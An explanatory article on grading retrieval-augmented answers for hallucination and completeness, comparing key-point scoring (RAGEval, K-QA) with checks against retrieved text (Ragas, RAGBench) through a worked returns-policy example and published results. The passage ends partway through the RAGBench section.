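# Hallucination and Completeness in Grading Retrieval-Augmented Answers

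## How an answer written from retrieved documents is graded

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers questions by searching a document collection for relevant passages and having a language model write an answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A retriever selected the few chunks that best matched the question, and a generator used those chunks and the question to produce the answer. Es, James and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ragas* that retrieval is useful because a language model alone cannot answer questions about events after its training, and even large models poorly memorise information that rarely appears in their training text. Current systems often add further steps, such as rewriting the question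 before the search or reordering the passages after it.

The generator can give answers that the retrieved passages don't contain. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions, a standard question set. When no retrieved passage contained the right answer, the system still gave it 11.8% of the time by drawing on what it had learned in training. These answers are correct, but a reader who checks the passages will find no support for them.

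An answer written from retrieved documents can fail by stating something false or by leaving out something the reader needed. Evaluators usually call the first failure hallucination and treat the second as a lack of completeness. They disagree about how to define each and whether to report them as two scores or combine them into one.

### What the grader has to hand

A fully equipped grader works from four texts: the question, the retrieved text (the passages the system fetched for the question), the system's answer, and a reference answer that the evaluator treats as correct. The evaluation package described in *ragR* (2026), written for the programming language R, logs all four for every question. Gan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models*, sort the possible checks by which text the grader compares with the answer. The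 grader checks whether the answer is relevant by comparing it with the question, whether it is faithful to its sources by comparing it with the retrieved text, and whether it is correct by comparing it with the reference answer.

Many graders have no reference answer because experts are expensive. Es and colleagues designed their metrics for that situation. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2024) instead created reference answers in *RAGEval*. They filled in templates with invented facts about companies, court cases and patients, had GPT-4o turn the facts into documents, and then had it write questions and answers about the documents. When a draft answer made a claim the documents did not support, they either found the missing passage or cut the claim.

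The retrieved text is useful to a grader even when a reference answer exists. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls retrieval-augmented systems harder to evaluate than a language model alone because both the retriever and the generator affect the answer. A reference answer can show that a fact is missing, but the grader needs the retrieved text to tell whether the retriever failed to find it or the generator left it out.

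### Splitting text into single facts

Long answers are rarely entirely true or entirely false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that ChatGPT's sentences at the time contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and that in 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some pieces but not others. An all-or-nothing grade loses most of that detail. In one of the paper's examples, it gives zero both to a biography with 66.7% of its facts right and to one with 10%. The researchers instead broke each text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and checked each fact separately.

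A grader can split either text into single checkable facts, called claims in the system's answer and key points in the reference answer. Key points are the older idea, dating back to the 2003 question-answering track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where they were called "nuggets". *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) restates the procedure. An assessor first lists the facts that belong in a good answer, including only facts whose presence in a response can be judged yes or no, and marks as "vital" those that a good answer must contain. The assessor then checks which nuggets each system's answer contains, judging by meaning, so the answer doesn't have to share any words with the list.

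Pradeep and colleagues used a judge model, a language model that grades, for both steps. For a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, the model listed the capture and sale of slaves to Europeans as a "vital" nugget and the growth of slavery within Africa as an "okay" one. The instructions allowed up to 30 nuggets per question, while Zhu and colleagues typically draw three to five key points from a reference answer. If every key point counts equally, a system that misses one fact loses a third of its score on a list of three and a thirtieth on a list of thirty.

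The choice of unit changes the scores substantially. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports results for the same biographies graded by claim and by sentence. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of claims were correct but only 46% of sentences, partly because one wrong detail can make a whole sentence incorrect. The researchers also excluded subjective claims from the claim count but kept every sentence in the sentence count, which accounts for part of the gap. When a second model regraded samples of the first grader's verdicts, the two agreed more on claims (Cohen's kappa of 0.78 to 0.84) than on sentences (0.63 to 0.70), where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. Splitting the text into claims introduced few errors. Two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated its source and 13 that made no sense without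 their context. They also found three claims that the splitter had missed.

Deciding how finely to split an answer into claims is harder. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) consider the sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". It divides naturally into a claim about each state, but one could also extract the claims that at least one state has such a ban and that California exists. They see no clear point at which to stop. A score that gives the share of correct claims therefore depends partly on how the answer is split, and extracting many trivially true claims will inflate it.

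Splitting an answer into claims can also remove the context that made a claim true. Metropolitansky and Larson give the hypothetical example of a guest, John Smith, who defends government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. If the claim becomes "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker who finds that Smith opposes regulation in health care may judge it false. Splitting can make a misleading paragraph look accurate, too. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about "Dick Hanley" that scores 100% because Wikipedia supports every fact in it, although the name is ambiguous and the paragraph as a whole is misleading. Methods that check each fact separately will miss this error, whichever score they are used to compute.

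### Entailment, contradiction and neutrality

Once the facts are separated, the grader compares each one with another text and decides how the two are related. Researchers call this task natural language inference, and they recognise three relations. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, used photo captions to explain them to some 2,500 online workers. For example, a caption describing two dogs running through a field entails the statement that there are animals outdoors. The caption is neutral towards the statement that some puppies are chasing a stick, which might or might not be true. It contradicts the statement that the pets are sitting on a couch, which cannot be true of the same scene. The workers produced about 570,000 labelled pairs on this pattern.

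One statement can entail another without being entailed by it, so a grader can check whether the reference answer entails the generated answer and, separately, whether the generated answer entails the reference. A vague answer can pass the first check and fail the second. If the reference says that a shop gives customers 30 days to return goods, it entails a generated answer that says returns are possible "for a limited time". The generated answer does not entail the 30-day limit, and a customer who reads it does not learn the deadline.

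Two statements contradict each other only if they concern the same thing. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence in which a boat sinks in the Pacific and another in which a boat sinks in the Atlantic. These contradict each other only if both describe the same boat. But if any two sentences are assumed to describe the same event, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts one about somebody's sandwich at lunch. Bowman and colleagues solved this by tying both sentences to one photograph. In grading, the question does much to ensure that the answer and the reference answer concern the same thing, since both respond to it. It gives less assurance about the retrieved text, which may include last year's rules or another company's.

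A neutral claim, one that the reference answer neither entails nor contradicts, may be a true detail that the reference's writer did not think worth including, or it may be invented. Some schemes do not separate neutral claims from contradictions. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) treats any claim that the reference answer does not entail as "incorrect". Zhu and colleagues keep all three outcomes but start from the key points. The answer can cover a key point, contradict it, or do neither, which counts as an omission.

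### Precision and recall

Most scores for generated answers are based on two measures that researchers first used for search engines, precision and recall. Suppose a collection contains 12 relevant documents, and a search returns eight documents, five of them relevant. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, here five out of eight. Recall is the share of relevant documents that were returned, here five out of 12. A search that returns only one document, which is relevant, has perfect precision but poor recall, while a search that returns the whole collection has perfect recall but poor precision.

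Ru and colleagues apply precision and recall to answers. Precision is the share of claims in the system's answer that the reference answer entails, and recall is the share of the reference answer's key points that the system's answer entails. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) uses similar measures, called "information precision" for factuality and "information recall" for coverage.

Recall was easier to measure than precision from the start. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees found that people agreed well enough on which concepts a definition should include for recall to be computable, but called precision "more problematic" and used the answer's length in characters as a crude substitute. Precision is harder because an assessor can list what a good answer must contain but not every other true thing it might contain.

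Completeness, the share of key points (nuggets) that the answer states correctly, is close to recall but differs in what earns credit. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that the main score counted only vital nuggets and gave no credit for partial matches. One of the evaluators in *Beyond Relevance* gives credit for a nugget only if the answer also cites a document that contains it, so an answer can convey a fact to its reader and get no credit for it.

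Hallucination, in its narrowest sense, means contradicting a key point. An answer with 80% precision is therefore not necessarily 20% hallucinated, because the remaining claims may include neutral ones, which neither match nor contradict a key point. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) acknowledges that precision against a reference answer penalises true claims that the reference omits, and defends the penalty on the ground that an answer should keep to what the reader asked. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes precision partly a measure of relevance, so a low score does not prove that an answer contains false claims.

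The two measures also have different denominators. Precision is calculated over the answer's claims, so one bad error lowers the score less in a long answer with many harmless true claims. The share of key points contradicted is calculated over the reference answer's facts, so padding does not change it. However, it misses invented claims about subjects that no key point covers.

Abstentions are also hard to grade. A reply such as "I don't know" makes no claims, so the share of its claims that are correct is undefined. Min and colleagues average only over the questions a model answered, and they warn that a model can raise its score by abstaining often or writing less. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of their requests.

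### Four answers about a returns policy

In an invented example, a customer asks a shop's chatbot how returns work. The reference answer has five key points, and the retrieved text contains the first four. The table illustrates these differences by comparing four answers against the key points.

| Key point | Retrieved text | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The return window is 30 days | Stated | Says 60 days | Stated | Stated | Absent |
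| 2. Items must be in their original packaging | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Absent |
| 3. The shop pays the refund within 14 days | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Absent |
| 4. The shop does not take back opened software | Stated | Stated | Absent | Stated | Absent |
| 5. Return shipping is free | Absent | Stated | Absent | Stated | Absent |
| Anything else | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Promises a gift voucher | "I don't know" |

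The 60 days in answer A contradict both the reference answer and the retrieved text. The voucher in answer C contradicts neither, since no key point mentions vouchers or rules them out. Answers A and C correctly mention free shipping, but the generator cannot have got this from the passages. Ru and colleagues call such a correct claim "self-knowledge" and count it against a system that is supposed to rely on its documents. Answer B omits the rule about opened software even though the generator received it, and omits free shipping because the passages did not include it.

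People could disagree about which answer is best. A customer who relies on A and posts a parcel on day 45 will get no refund, although the rest of A is correct. B contains no errors, but it omits an exclusion that a customer with an opened game will discover only after sending it back. C gives the whole policy but adds a promise the shop never made. D contains no errors because it gives the customer no information. The shop's lawyer might well prefer D to A, while a customer in a hurry would probably choose C.

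## The case for two separate scores against a reference answer

The lawyer and the customer rank the four answers differently because errors and omissions affect them differently. If an evaluator scores errors and omissions separately, both readers can decide for themselves how much weight to give each score. The lawyer can pick a system with few contradictions and the customer one that leaves little out, using the same table of results. The people who maintain the system can also use the two scores to see whether it is getting deadlines wrong or leaving them out.

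Both scores use one list of key points, which is fixed before any system answers and is the same for every system, so padding an answer cannot dilute its errors. *RAGEval* sorts the key points into those the answer covers, contradicts or omits. Zhu and colleagues argue that this gives more stable and comparable scores than asking a judge model to rate an answer directly. *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) had already used a similar split to grade answers to patients' questions, with physicians supplying the key points.

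### Starting from invented facts

Zhu and colleagues avoid most of the cost of expert answers by generating their documents from invented facts. They start with a small set of sample documents from a domain such as law. A language model reduces these to a schema, an empty form with a field for each kind of fact. The form for a criminal judgment has fields for the court, the judge, the defendant, the date of arrest, the crime and the sentence. The researchers tidy the forms by hand. Simple rules then fill in some fields with values from prepared lists, and a language model writes the more complicated entries. One completed form describes J. Gonzalez, a senior tax inspector sentenced to five years in prison for taking bribes. GPT-4o turns this form into a full judgment with a case number and a list of evidence.

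GPT-4o also uses the completed form to write seven types of question. Some ask for a single fact, such as the date of the judgment. Others require the system to combine facts from several places, compare amounts, put events in order or summarise a case. About 7.5% have no answer in the documents. The researchers correct GPT-4o's draft answers against the documents, and a language model then lists the key points of each answer.

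Key points from the same answer can overlap. In one example from the instructions, the question is which of two companies made the larger acquisition. The key points are that Huaxia Entertainment's was larger, that it came to 120 million yuan, and that Top Shopping Mall's came to 50 million. A system that misreads 120 million as 40 million will probably also name the wrong company, and will then contradict two of the three key points because of a single error.

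The resulting dataset, DragonBall, has 6,711 questions in Chinese and English about finance, law and medicine. Eight annotators checked 420 of the questions and answers, and the average scores for each field and language ranged from 4.76 to 4.94 out of 5. An answer got 4 if it was correct but contained redundant information. That information could become surplus key points, which would lower a concise answer's completeness score.

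Because the companies and patients are fictional, a model cannot easily answer from what it learned in training. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues ran their own retrieval system on DragonBall's 3,108 English questions for *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025). Their classifier attributed only four of the 832 wrong answers mainly to the model's reliance on its own knowledge. Zhu and colleagues presented the final version of their work at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Vienna in July 2025.

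### Three shares of one list

The judge model receives the question, the system's answer and the key points, and gives each key point exactly one of three labels. If there are *n* key points, and the answer covers *c* of them and contradicts *h*, the scores are:

Completeness = *c* / *n*

Hallucination = *h* / *n*

Irrelevance = 1 − Completeness − Hallucination = (*n* − *c* − *h*) / *n*

Irrelevance is therefore the share of key points that the answer omits. The name is misleading, since an answer full of irrelevant text still scores zero if it covers every key point.

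The judge model is instructed to be strict about conflicts but lenient about detail. In one example, a bank's fee income fell by 21.6%, so an answer that gives 20.7% counts as a contradiction. An answer can cover a key point without repeating every detail, provided it includes the essential information. The judge must treat missing important content as an omission, never as a contradiction.

The four answers about the shop's returns policy get these scores:

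| Answer | Completeness | Hallucination | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives 60 days instead of 30 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B: omits two rules | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C: gives the whole policy and invents a voucher | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D: "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Answer A shows why completeness alone is not enough. Suppose A had left out the return window instead of getting it wrong. Its completeness would still be 0.8, but its hallucination score would fall to 0 and its irrelevance would rise to 0.2. The difference matters to the customer, who might look up a missing deadline but has no reason to check one the chatbot has given.

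Answer C, whose voucher no key point covers, scores exactly the same as an answer that gives the whole policy and promises nothing extra.

The three scores always sum to 1, so any two of them determine the third. A system with 90% completeness cannot have a hallucination score above 10%, while a system with 50% completeness could have one anywhere from 0 to 50%. When completeness rises by ten points, contradictions and omissions together must fall by ten. If better models score higher on completeness and lower on hallucination, some of that pattern is due to arithmetic. The second score shows how the key points that the system failed to cover are split between contradictions and omissions.

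### RAGEval's results for nine models

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 and 2024, all of them now well behind the best. Each model received the five passages that best matched the question. The sample had 50 questions of each type for each field and language, or 2,100 in all. The English results were as follows, in per cent, with the models in order of completeness:

| Model | Completeness | Hallucination | Irrelevance | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
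|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 69.4 | 13.8 | 16.9 | 23.3 | 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 68.4 | 15.7 | 15.9 | 19.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 65.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 23.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 64.4 | 15.5 | 20.1 | 24.0 | 4.8 |
| MiniCPM3-4B | 64.1 | 16.4 | 19.5 | 28.0 | 6.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.6 | 15.1 | 21.3 | 25.2 | 5.1 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 62.8 | 17.7 | 19.6 | 21.6 | 4.1 |
| MiniCPM-2B | 57.9 | 19.5 | 22.6 | 26.9 | 6.4 |
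| Baichuan-2-7B | 57.4 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 30.7 | 8.8 |

Llama3-8B ranks sixth on completeness but second on hallucination. It contradicted slightly fewer key points than GPT-3.5-Turbo but omitted many more. Someone who mainly wants to avoid false statements could reasonably prefer it, but couldn't tell this from the completeness score alone. The gap in hallucination is only 0.6 points, though, so a different sample of questions might reverse it.

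The results differ more clearly between the two languages. All nine models omitted more key points than they contradicted in English, but contradicted more than they omitted in Chinese. GPT-4o, for example, contradicted 12.1% of the Chinese key points and omitted 8.8%. The Chinese and English documents are different, so the difference in results may come from the data rather than from how well the models handle each language. Either way, someone trying to improve a Chinese system would want to look at contradictions first.

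The last two columns are older scores that measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference answer's. BLEU counts the short runs of words that the two texts share. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. Baichuan-2-7B had the best result on both scores, but the lowest completeness and the highest hallucination score of the nine models. It also led on both overlap scores in Chinese, with a ROUGE-L of 38.3% against GPT-4o's 21.3%, although GPT-4o covered 79.1% of the key points and Baichuan-2-7B only 60.3%.

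Suppose the reference answer contains the sentence "The shop pays the refund within 14 days". An answer with "The shop pays the refund within 40 days" matches seven of its eight words but gets the deadline wrong, which is the only thing the customer needs. The correct answer "You will have your money back in two weeks" matches none of them. Word overlap also combines false and missing content in one number that does not distinguish them.

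The mismatch alone does not prove that the key-point scores are right, because two poor scores can also disagree. To support their scores, Zhu and colleagues compared the judge model's results with those of human graders and found them close on average.

They also tried giving the generator two, five or eight passages, using Llama3-8B:

| Passages | Completeness, English | Hallucination, English | Irrelevance, English | Completeness, Chinese | Hallucination, Chinese | Irrelevance, Chinese |
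|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.3 | 22.3 | 26.4 | 55.0 | 24.5 | 20.5 |
| 5 | 64.0 | 16.8 | 19.2 | 70.4 | 18.6 | 11.0 |
| 8 | 69.4 | 14.0 | 16.6 | 72.3 | 17.1 | 10.6 |

Extra passages supplied facts that the generator lacked, and they reduced contradictions as well as omissions. The English system's completeness rose by 12.7 points between two and five passages, with about 5.5 points coming from fewer contradictions and 7.2 from fewer omissions. With too little information, the model seems to have given wrong answers almost as readily as incomplete ones.

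Raising the number of passages from five to eight helped less, particularly in Chinese, where completeness rose by only two points. Zhu and colleagues warn that hallucination could rise again if the additional passages were mostly irrelevant and misled the generator.

### Physicians' statements in K-QA

Manes and colleagues chose the more expensive option of asking doctors. They collected 1,212 questions that patients had asked physicians on K Health, an online medical service, choosing ones a doctor could answer without knowing the patient's history. Six physicians answered 201 of them, and a seventh reviewed the answers. The writers could consult medical references without a time limit but could not use language models. The work took about 400 hours and cost about $26,000.

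Six other doctors then split the answers into 1,589 statements, starting from a draft by GPT-4. They labeled 892 as Must Have, meaning a patient needs to hear them, and 697 as Nice to Have, meaning useful but not clinically crucial. When a patient asked about the itchiness of ringworm, for example, the doctors marked three statements as Must Have and a fourth, with general information about ringworm, as Nice to Have. Splitting and sorting added about $3,500, which brought the total to nearly $150 per answer.

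The doctors had to be careful about how they split the reference answer into statements. For a diabetic patient with high blood pressure, a recommended treatment includes one of two kinds of drug, ACE inhibitors or ARBs, but never both. If each drug were recommended in its own statement, an answer that told the patient to take both would cover both statements and score well while giving dangerous advice. The doctors therefore wrote a single Must Have statement containing the words "but not both", which such an answer contradicts.

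The two scores are:

Comp = Must Have statements that the answer entails / all Must Have statements

Hall = number of statements, Must Have or Nice to Have, that the answer contradicts

Comp measures completeness over the Must Have statements only, because the choice of supplementary facts is somewhat arbitrary and a model should not lose marks for making a different one. Hall includes the supplementary statements too, because a false statement about a minor matter is still false.

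In the returns policy example, suppose the shop marks the 30-day window and the exclusion of opened software as Must Have, and the other three key points as Nice to Have. Answer A gets the software rule right and the window wrong, so its Comp is 0.5 and its Hall is 1. Answer B gives the window and omits the software rule, so its Comp is also 0.5, but its Hall is 0. Omitting free shipping doesn't lower B's Comp, because that point is only Nice to Have. Answer C has a Comp of 1 and a Hall of 0, and Answer D has 0 for both.

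The two scores are less closely linked than in *RAGEval*. An answer that covers every Must Have statement can still contradict several Nice to Have ones, so a perfect Comp does not guarantee a Hall of zero. Manes and colleagues also give a general formula in which each statement has its own weight, and treat Must Have and Nice to Have as its simplest case.

The published Hall figures are easy to misread as percentages because the other columns in the table are percentages. The best system's figure is 15.4. Manes and colleagues say this system contradicted roughly 30 statements, and 31 contradictions over 201 answers come to 15.4 per 100 answers. A rate of 15.4% of the 1,589 statements would have meant about 245 contradictions. The actual share was about 2%.

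A low Hall is also easy to achieve. An empty answer contradicts nothing and gets a perfect score, as Manes and colleagues acknowledge. A system that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten every model they tested on Hall but scored zero on Comp. Reporting Hall without Comp may therefore reward systems for not answering.

### Retrieval, worked examples and abstention in K-QA

Manes and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in four set-ups in January 2024. The models received either the question alone or the question with passages from medical websites for the public, such as those of the Mayo Clinic and Britain's National Health Service. In half of the set-ups, the prompt also included three worked examples (in-context learning). The fourth column below shows the published Hall figures converted into numbers of contradictions.

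| System | Comp (%) | Hall (per 100 answers) | Contradictions in 201 answers | Questions answered (%) | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.2 | 27.9 | 56 | 100 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5, examples | 59.5 | 23.4 | 47 | 99.5 | 80 |
| GPT-3.5, retrieval | 50.5 | 17.9 | 36 | 89.0 | 96 |
| GPT-3.5, both | 62.9 | 15.4 | 31 | 96.0 | 173 |
| GPT-4 | 57.5 | 23.9 | 48 | 100 | 63 |
| GPT-4, examples | 67.7 | 25.4 | 51 | 100 | 133 |
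| GPT-4, retrieval | 52.2 | 22.9 | 46 | 91.5 | 90 |
| GPT-4, both | 65.2 | 24.4 | 49 | 100 | 130 |

The worked examples improved completeness in every comparison. They came with instructions to cover special cases such as children, pregnant women and people with allergies, so the gain may come as much from the instructions as from the examples. GPT-4's answers more than doubled in length, but length alone does not explain completeness. Google's Bard wrote 242 words per answer, nearly three times as many as the physicians, and covered 62.5% of the Must Have statements.

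Retrieval without examples lowered both scores. Under the prompt, the models had to use only the passages provided and reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. GPT-3.5 declined 11% of the questions and GPT-4 declined 8.5%. Since "I don't know" gets zero on both measures, dividing each score by the share of questions answered gives the score for the remaining answers. GPT-3.5 then has a Comp of about 57, almost the same as without retrieval, and a Hall of about 20, still well below the 27.9 it had without retrieval. GPT-4's Comp also returns to about 57, but its Hall rises to 25, slightly above its score without retrieval.

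Retrieval therefore seems to have made GPT-3.5's answers more accurate, while GPT-4 had fewer contradictions only because it answered fewer questions. This comparison is rough because the questions the models declined may have been unusually hard. Manes and colleagues conclude more generally that retrieval from medical sources reduces hallucinations. Their best support is GPT-3.5 with both retrieval and examples, which had a Comp of 65.5 and a Hall of 16.1 on the questions it answered, still the lowest Hall of any system. Adding retrieval to the examples removed two of GPT-4's 51 contradictions.

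They also suggest that larger GPT models introduce more hallucinations. GPT-4 had more contradictions than GPT-3.5 in three of the four set-ups, but fewer when both models worked from the question alone. Many of the differences are only a handful of statements, so a few different judgements by the grader could change the ranking.

Reporting both numbers makes the choice between systems explicit. GPT-4 with examples was the most complete, and GPT-3.5 with examples and retrieval had the fewest contradictions. Which is better depends on how many omissions a patient would accept to avoid one false statement, and that number may depend on the statement. One model told a patient that Buspar and Zoloft had no known major interactions, although the physician had warned that the combination may increase the risk of serotonin syndrome. That counts as one contradiction, the same as a mistake about a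 Nice to Have detail.

### Later use of the questions and key points

Researchers have since reused both datasets, usually with other ways of scoring the answers. *MCompassRAG* (Abaskohi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used DragonBall to test how well a search method finds the right passages. Leung and colleagues had a judge model mark each DragonBall answer as correct or incorrect and then sort the incorrect ones by cause. *OLAPH* (2024) extended the Must Have and Nice to Have distinction to three other sets of medical questions, because K-QA had only about 200 expert answers. The researchers generated answers and statements for the new questions and had medical experts assess them.

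*Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also labels each key point. It tested 17 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 7,500 questions about American companies' financial filings. Judge models label each key point as present, partial, missing or incorrect. This separates omissions from contradictions and adds a label for answers that convey only part of a fact, which a judge using *RAGEval*'s scheme has to force into one of three categories. Accuracy fell by 18.6% when the questions moved from a single document to one company's filings over several years, and by 14.35% when they asked for comparisons between companies. Jiang and colleagues link the decline to invented comparisons and to confusion over years and companies.

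*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up to K-QA. It tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B with and without retrieval on 100 K-QA questions, with their Must Have statements, and 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Medical experts did the grading. Retrieval lowered the share of Must Have statements that the answers covered, by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 5.4 points for Llama.

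The experts had also marked which passages were relevant, so Kim and colleagues could look for the reason. Only 22% of the 16 passages retrieved for each question were relevant, and together the passages supported a third of the Must Have statements. When a passage supported a statement and the model cited that passage, retrieval raised GPT-4o's coverage of those statements from 68.2% to 71.7%. When no passage supported a statement, Llama's coverage fell from 51.3% without retrieval to 44.8% with it. The model apparently left out things it would otherwise have mentioned. Manes and colleagues had also seen completeness fall with retrieval, but their models had instructions to abstain.

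### Inventions that no key point covers

Kim and colleagues kept K-QA's Must Have statements but replaced its hallucination score. Answer C shows why, since its invented voucher doesn't affect any score in either scheme. Manes and colleagues write that Hall discourages models from making "any sort of false medical statements", but it can only discourage those that conflict with the physician's answer. If an answer about ringworm covers every Must Have statement and then recommends a useless remedy, its Hall is zero unless the physician's answer happened to rule that remedy out.

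Many invented claims do contradict a key point. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples from DragonBall, the system is asked for a patient's medical history and invents a history of Parkinson's disease. The reference answer describes the patient as generally healthy before the symptoms began, so a grader would find a contradiction. A grader can also catch inventions on questions that the documents cannot answer. When asked where a fictional retailer's shares trade, the system named the New York Stock Exchange, but the reference answer was "Unable to answer". A grader who treats "Unable to answer" as a key point can count the invented exchange as a contradiction. An abstention would be correct here, although it scores zero completeness on any other question.

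A careful author can also write key points that anticipate particular errors, as the doctors did with "but not both". The shop could add a key point that customers get no voucher for returning goods, but it could not do this for every promise a chatbot might make up.

It is hard to tell from the available data how often invented content goes undetected. Leung and colleagues analysed 832 wrong answers, and fabricated content was the cause the classifier named most often for only 34 of them. It named misinterpretation of the passages for 178 and missed retrieval for 229. After they changed how they split the documents and passed more passages to the generator, wrong answers fell to 534, but the number attributed to fabrication rose to 53. These counts suggest that outright invention is seldom the main reason for a wrong answer. They are less informative about answers like C, because the classifier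 only examined answers that the judge model had already marked as incorrect, and a judge might well pass an answer that gives the whole policy and adds an invented voucher. The classifier also matched the human annotators' choice of error type only 40% of the time.

Kim and colleagues closed the gap by having the experts check the accuracy of the models' answers as well as their coverage of the required content. GPT-4o split the answers into 15,970 statements, and the experts judged each one true or false, whether or not the reference answer covered it. Without retrieval, 68% of GPT-4o's answers were free of false statements. Retrieval lowered this share by six points but lowered the share of individual statements that were true by only 1.6 points, since a single false statement is enough to exclude an answer from the first count.

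This method would catch the voucher, but it loses much of the appeal of the key-point scores. The two scores no longer share a list, each system's answers need fresh checking, and the experts agreed less often about whether a statement was true than about whether an answer covered a key point. The experts could also use their medical knowledge to judge statements that were not in the reference answer, which a judge model with only the reference answer cannot do.

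## The case for checking answers against the retrieved text

A judge model can catch answer C's invented voucher without outside knowledge by checking the passages the system retrieved, none of which mentions a voucher. Many evaluators therefore define a hallucination as a claim that the retrieved text does not support, whether or not the claim is true.

The main practical argument for checking answers against the retrieved text is that most questions people ask a live system have no reference answer. Experts cannot write one for every question, because users, such as a shop's customers, will keep asking things nobody anticipated. In *RAGVUE*, Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald (2026) add that reference answers become unreliable when the subject matter shifts. The retrieved text exists for every question because the system fetches it before answering, so an evaluator can check past conversations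 as easily as a prepared test.

Another reason to check answers against the retrieved text is that a company offering such a system usually promises that the answers come from its documents. Es and colleagues argue that the retrieved text should serve as a justification for the answer, especially in fields such as law, where information changes constantly. The company breaks its promise when the model adds a true claim from memory, such as the free shipping in answers A and C. The model may have guessed this from what other shops do. If this shop starts charging for returns, the model may keep making the same guess even though the documents have changed.

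Judges also detect false answers better when they have a relevant text to check against. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on spotting false answers to medical questions, with and without a passage containing the correct information. Thirteen of the 14 improved with the passage. GPT-4o's F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, rose from 0.74 to 0.88, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 0.61 to 0.84. Retrieved text would probably help less, because *MedHallu* always supplied a passage with the answer in it and a retriever sometimes fails to find one.

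### Faithfulness in Ragas

Es and colleagues turned this definition into a score that needs only the question, the answer and the retrieved text. It takes three steps:

1. A judge model reads the question and the answer, and rewrites each sentence of the answer as one or more short statements.
2. The judge model reads the retrieved text and decides whether it supports each statement. It writes a brief explanation before each yes or no.
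3. The evaluator divides the number of supported statements, |*V*|, by the number of all statements, |*S*|.

Faithfulness = |*V*| / |*S*|

A statement counts as supported if a reader could infer it from the text, so the wording can differ. The judge has no separate verdict for contradictions, so in answer A it rejects both the 60-day window, where the text gives 30 days, and free shipping, which the text doesn't mention. A's faithfulness is 3/5. B makes three claims, all supported, and scores 3/3. C scores 4/6 because the text supports neither free shipping nor the voucher. D makes no claims, so its score is undefined.

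B is now the best answer, even though it covers the fewest key points. A and C each contain two unsupported claims and get similar scores, although A's wrong deadline could cost a customer the whole refund.

To test the method, Es and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia pages about events that had happened since the start of 2022, after ChatGPT's training data ended. ChatGPT answered a question about each page twice, once with the page's introduction and once without it, and two people chose the more faithful answer. Ragas's choice matched theirs 95% of the time. The match was 72% when ChatGPT instead rated each answer from 0 to 10, and 54% when it picked the better answer directly.

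Checking statements one at a time clearly beat asking for an overall verdict. But the test was easy because half the answers came from a model with no information about the event. It does not show how well Ragas finds one bad claim in an otherwise faithful answer, which is the usual problem in practice.

Faithfulness does not measure omissions. Ragas penalises them in a separate score, answer relevance. A judge model generates several questions that the answer might be responding to, and the score is their average similarity to the real question. When people compared an ordinary answer with a deliberately incomplete one, this score agreed with them 78% of the time. But it only roughly indicates what is missing. Answers B and C would both lead the model to generate questions about the shop's returns policy, so they would probably get similar scores despite B's two omissions.

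### Completeness without a reference answer

In *RAGBench*, Friel, Belyi and Sanyal (2024) wanted a more direct measure of completeness that still did not need a reference answer. They collected about 100,000 examples from 12 datasets, including questions about company accounts, legal contracts and the user manual for a Jeep. For each example, GPT-4 marked which sentences in the retrieved text were relevant to the question and which the answer used. It also marked which sentences in the answer were supported by the text.

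Under their measure of hallucination, adherence, an answer passes only if the retrieved text supports all of it, so B passes while A and C fail. An answer fails whether one of its thirty sentences is unsupported or all of them are, but the shop's lawyer can use the score to see how many customers received at least one unsupported promise. The share of answers that failed ranged from about 1% in the legal and financial datasets to 16% in a dataset of questions about coronavirus research.

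For completeness, let *R* be the relevant part of the retrieved text and *U* the part that the answer uses:

Completeness = length of the overlap between *R* and *U* / length of *R*

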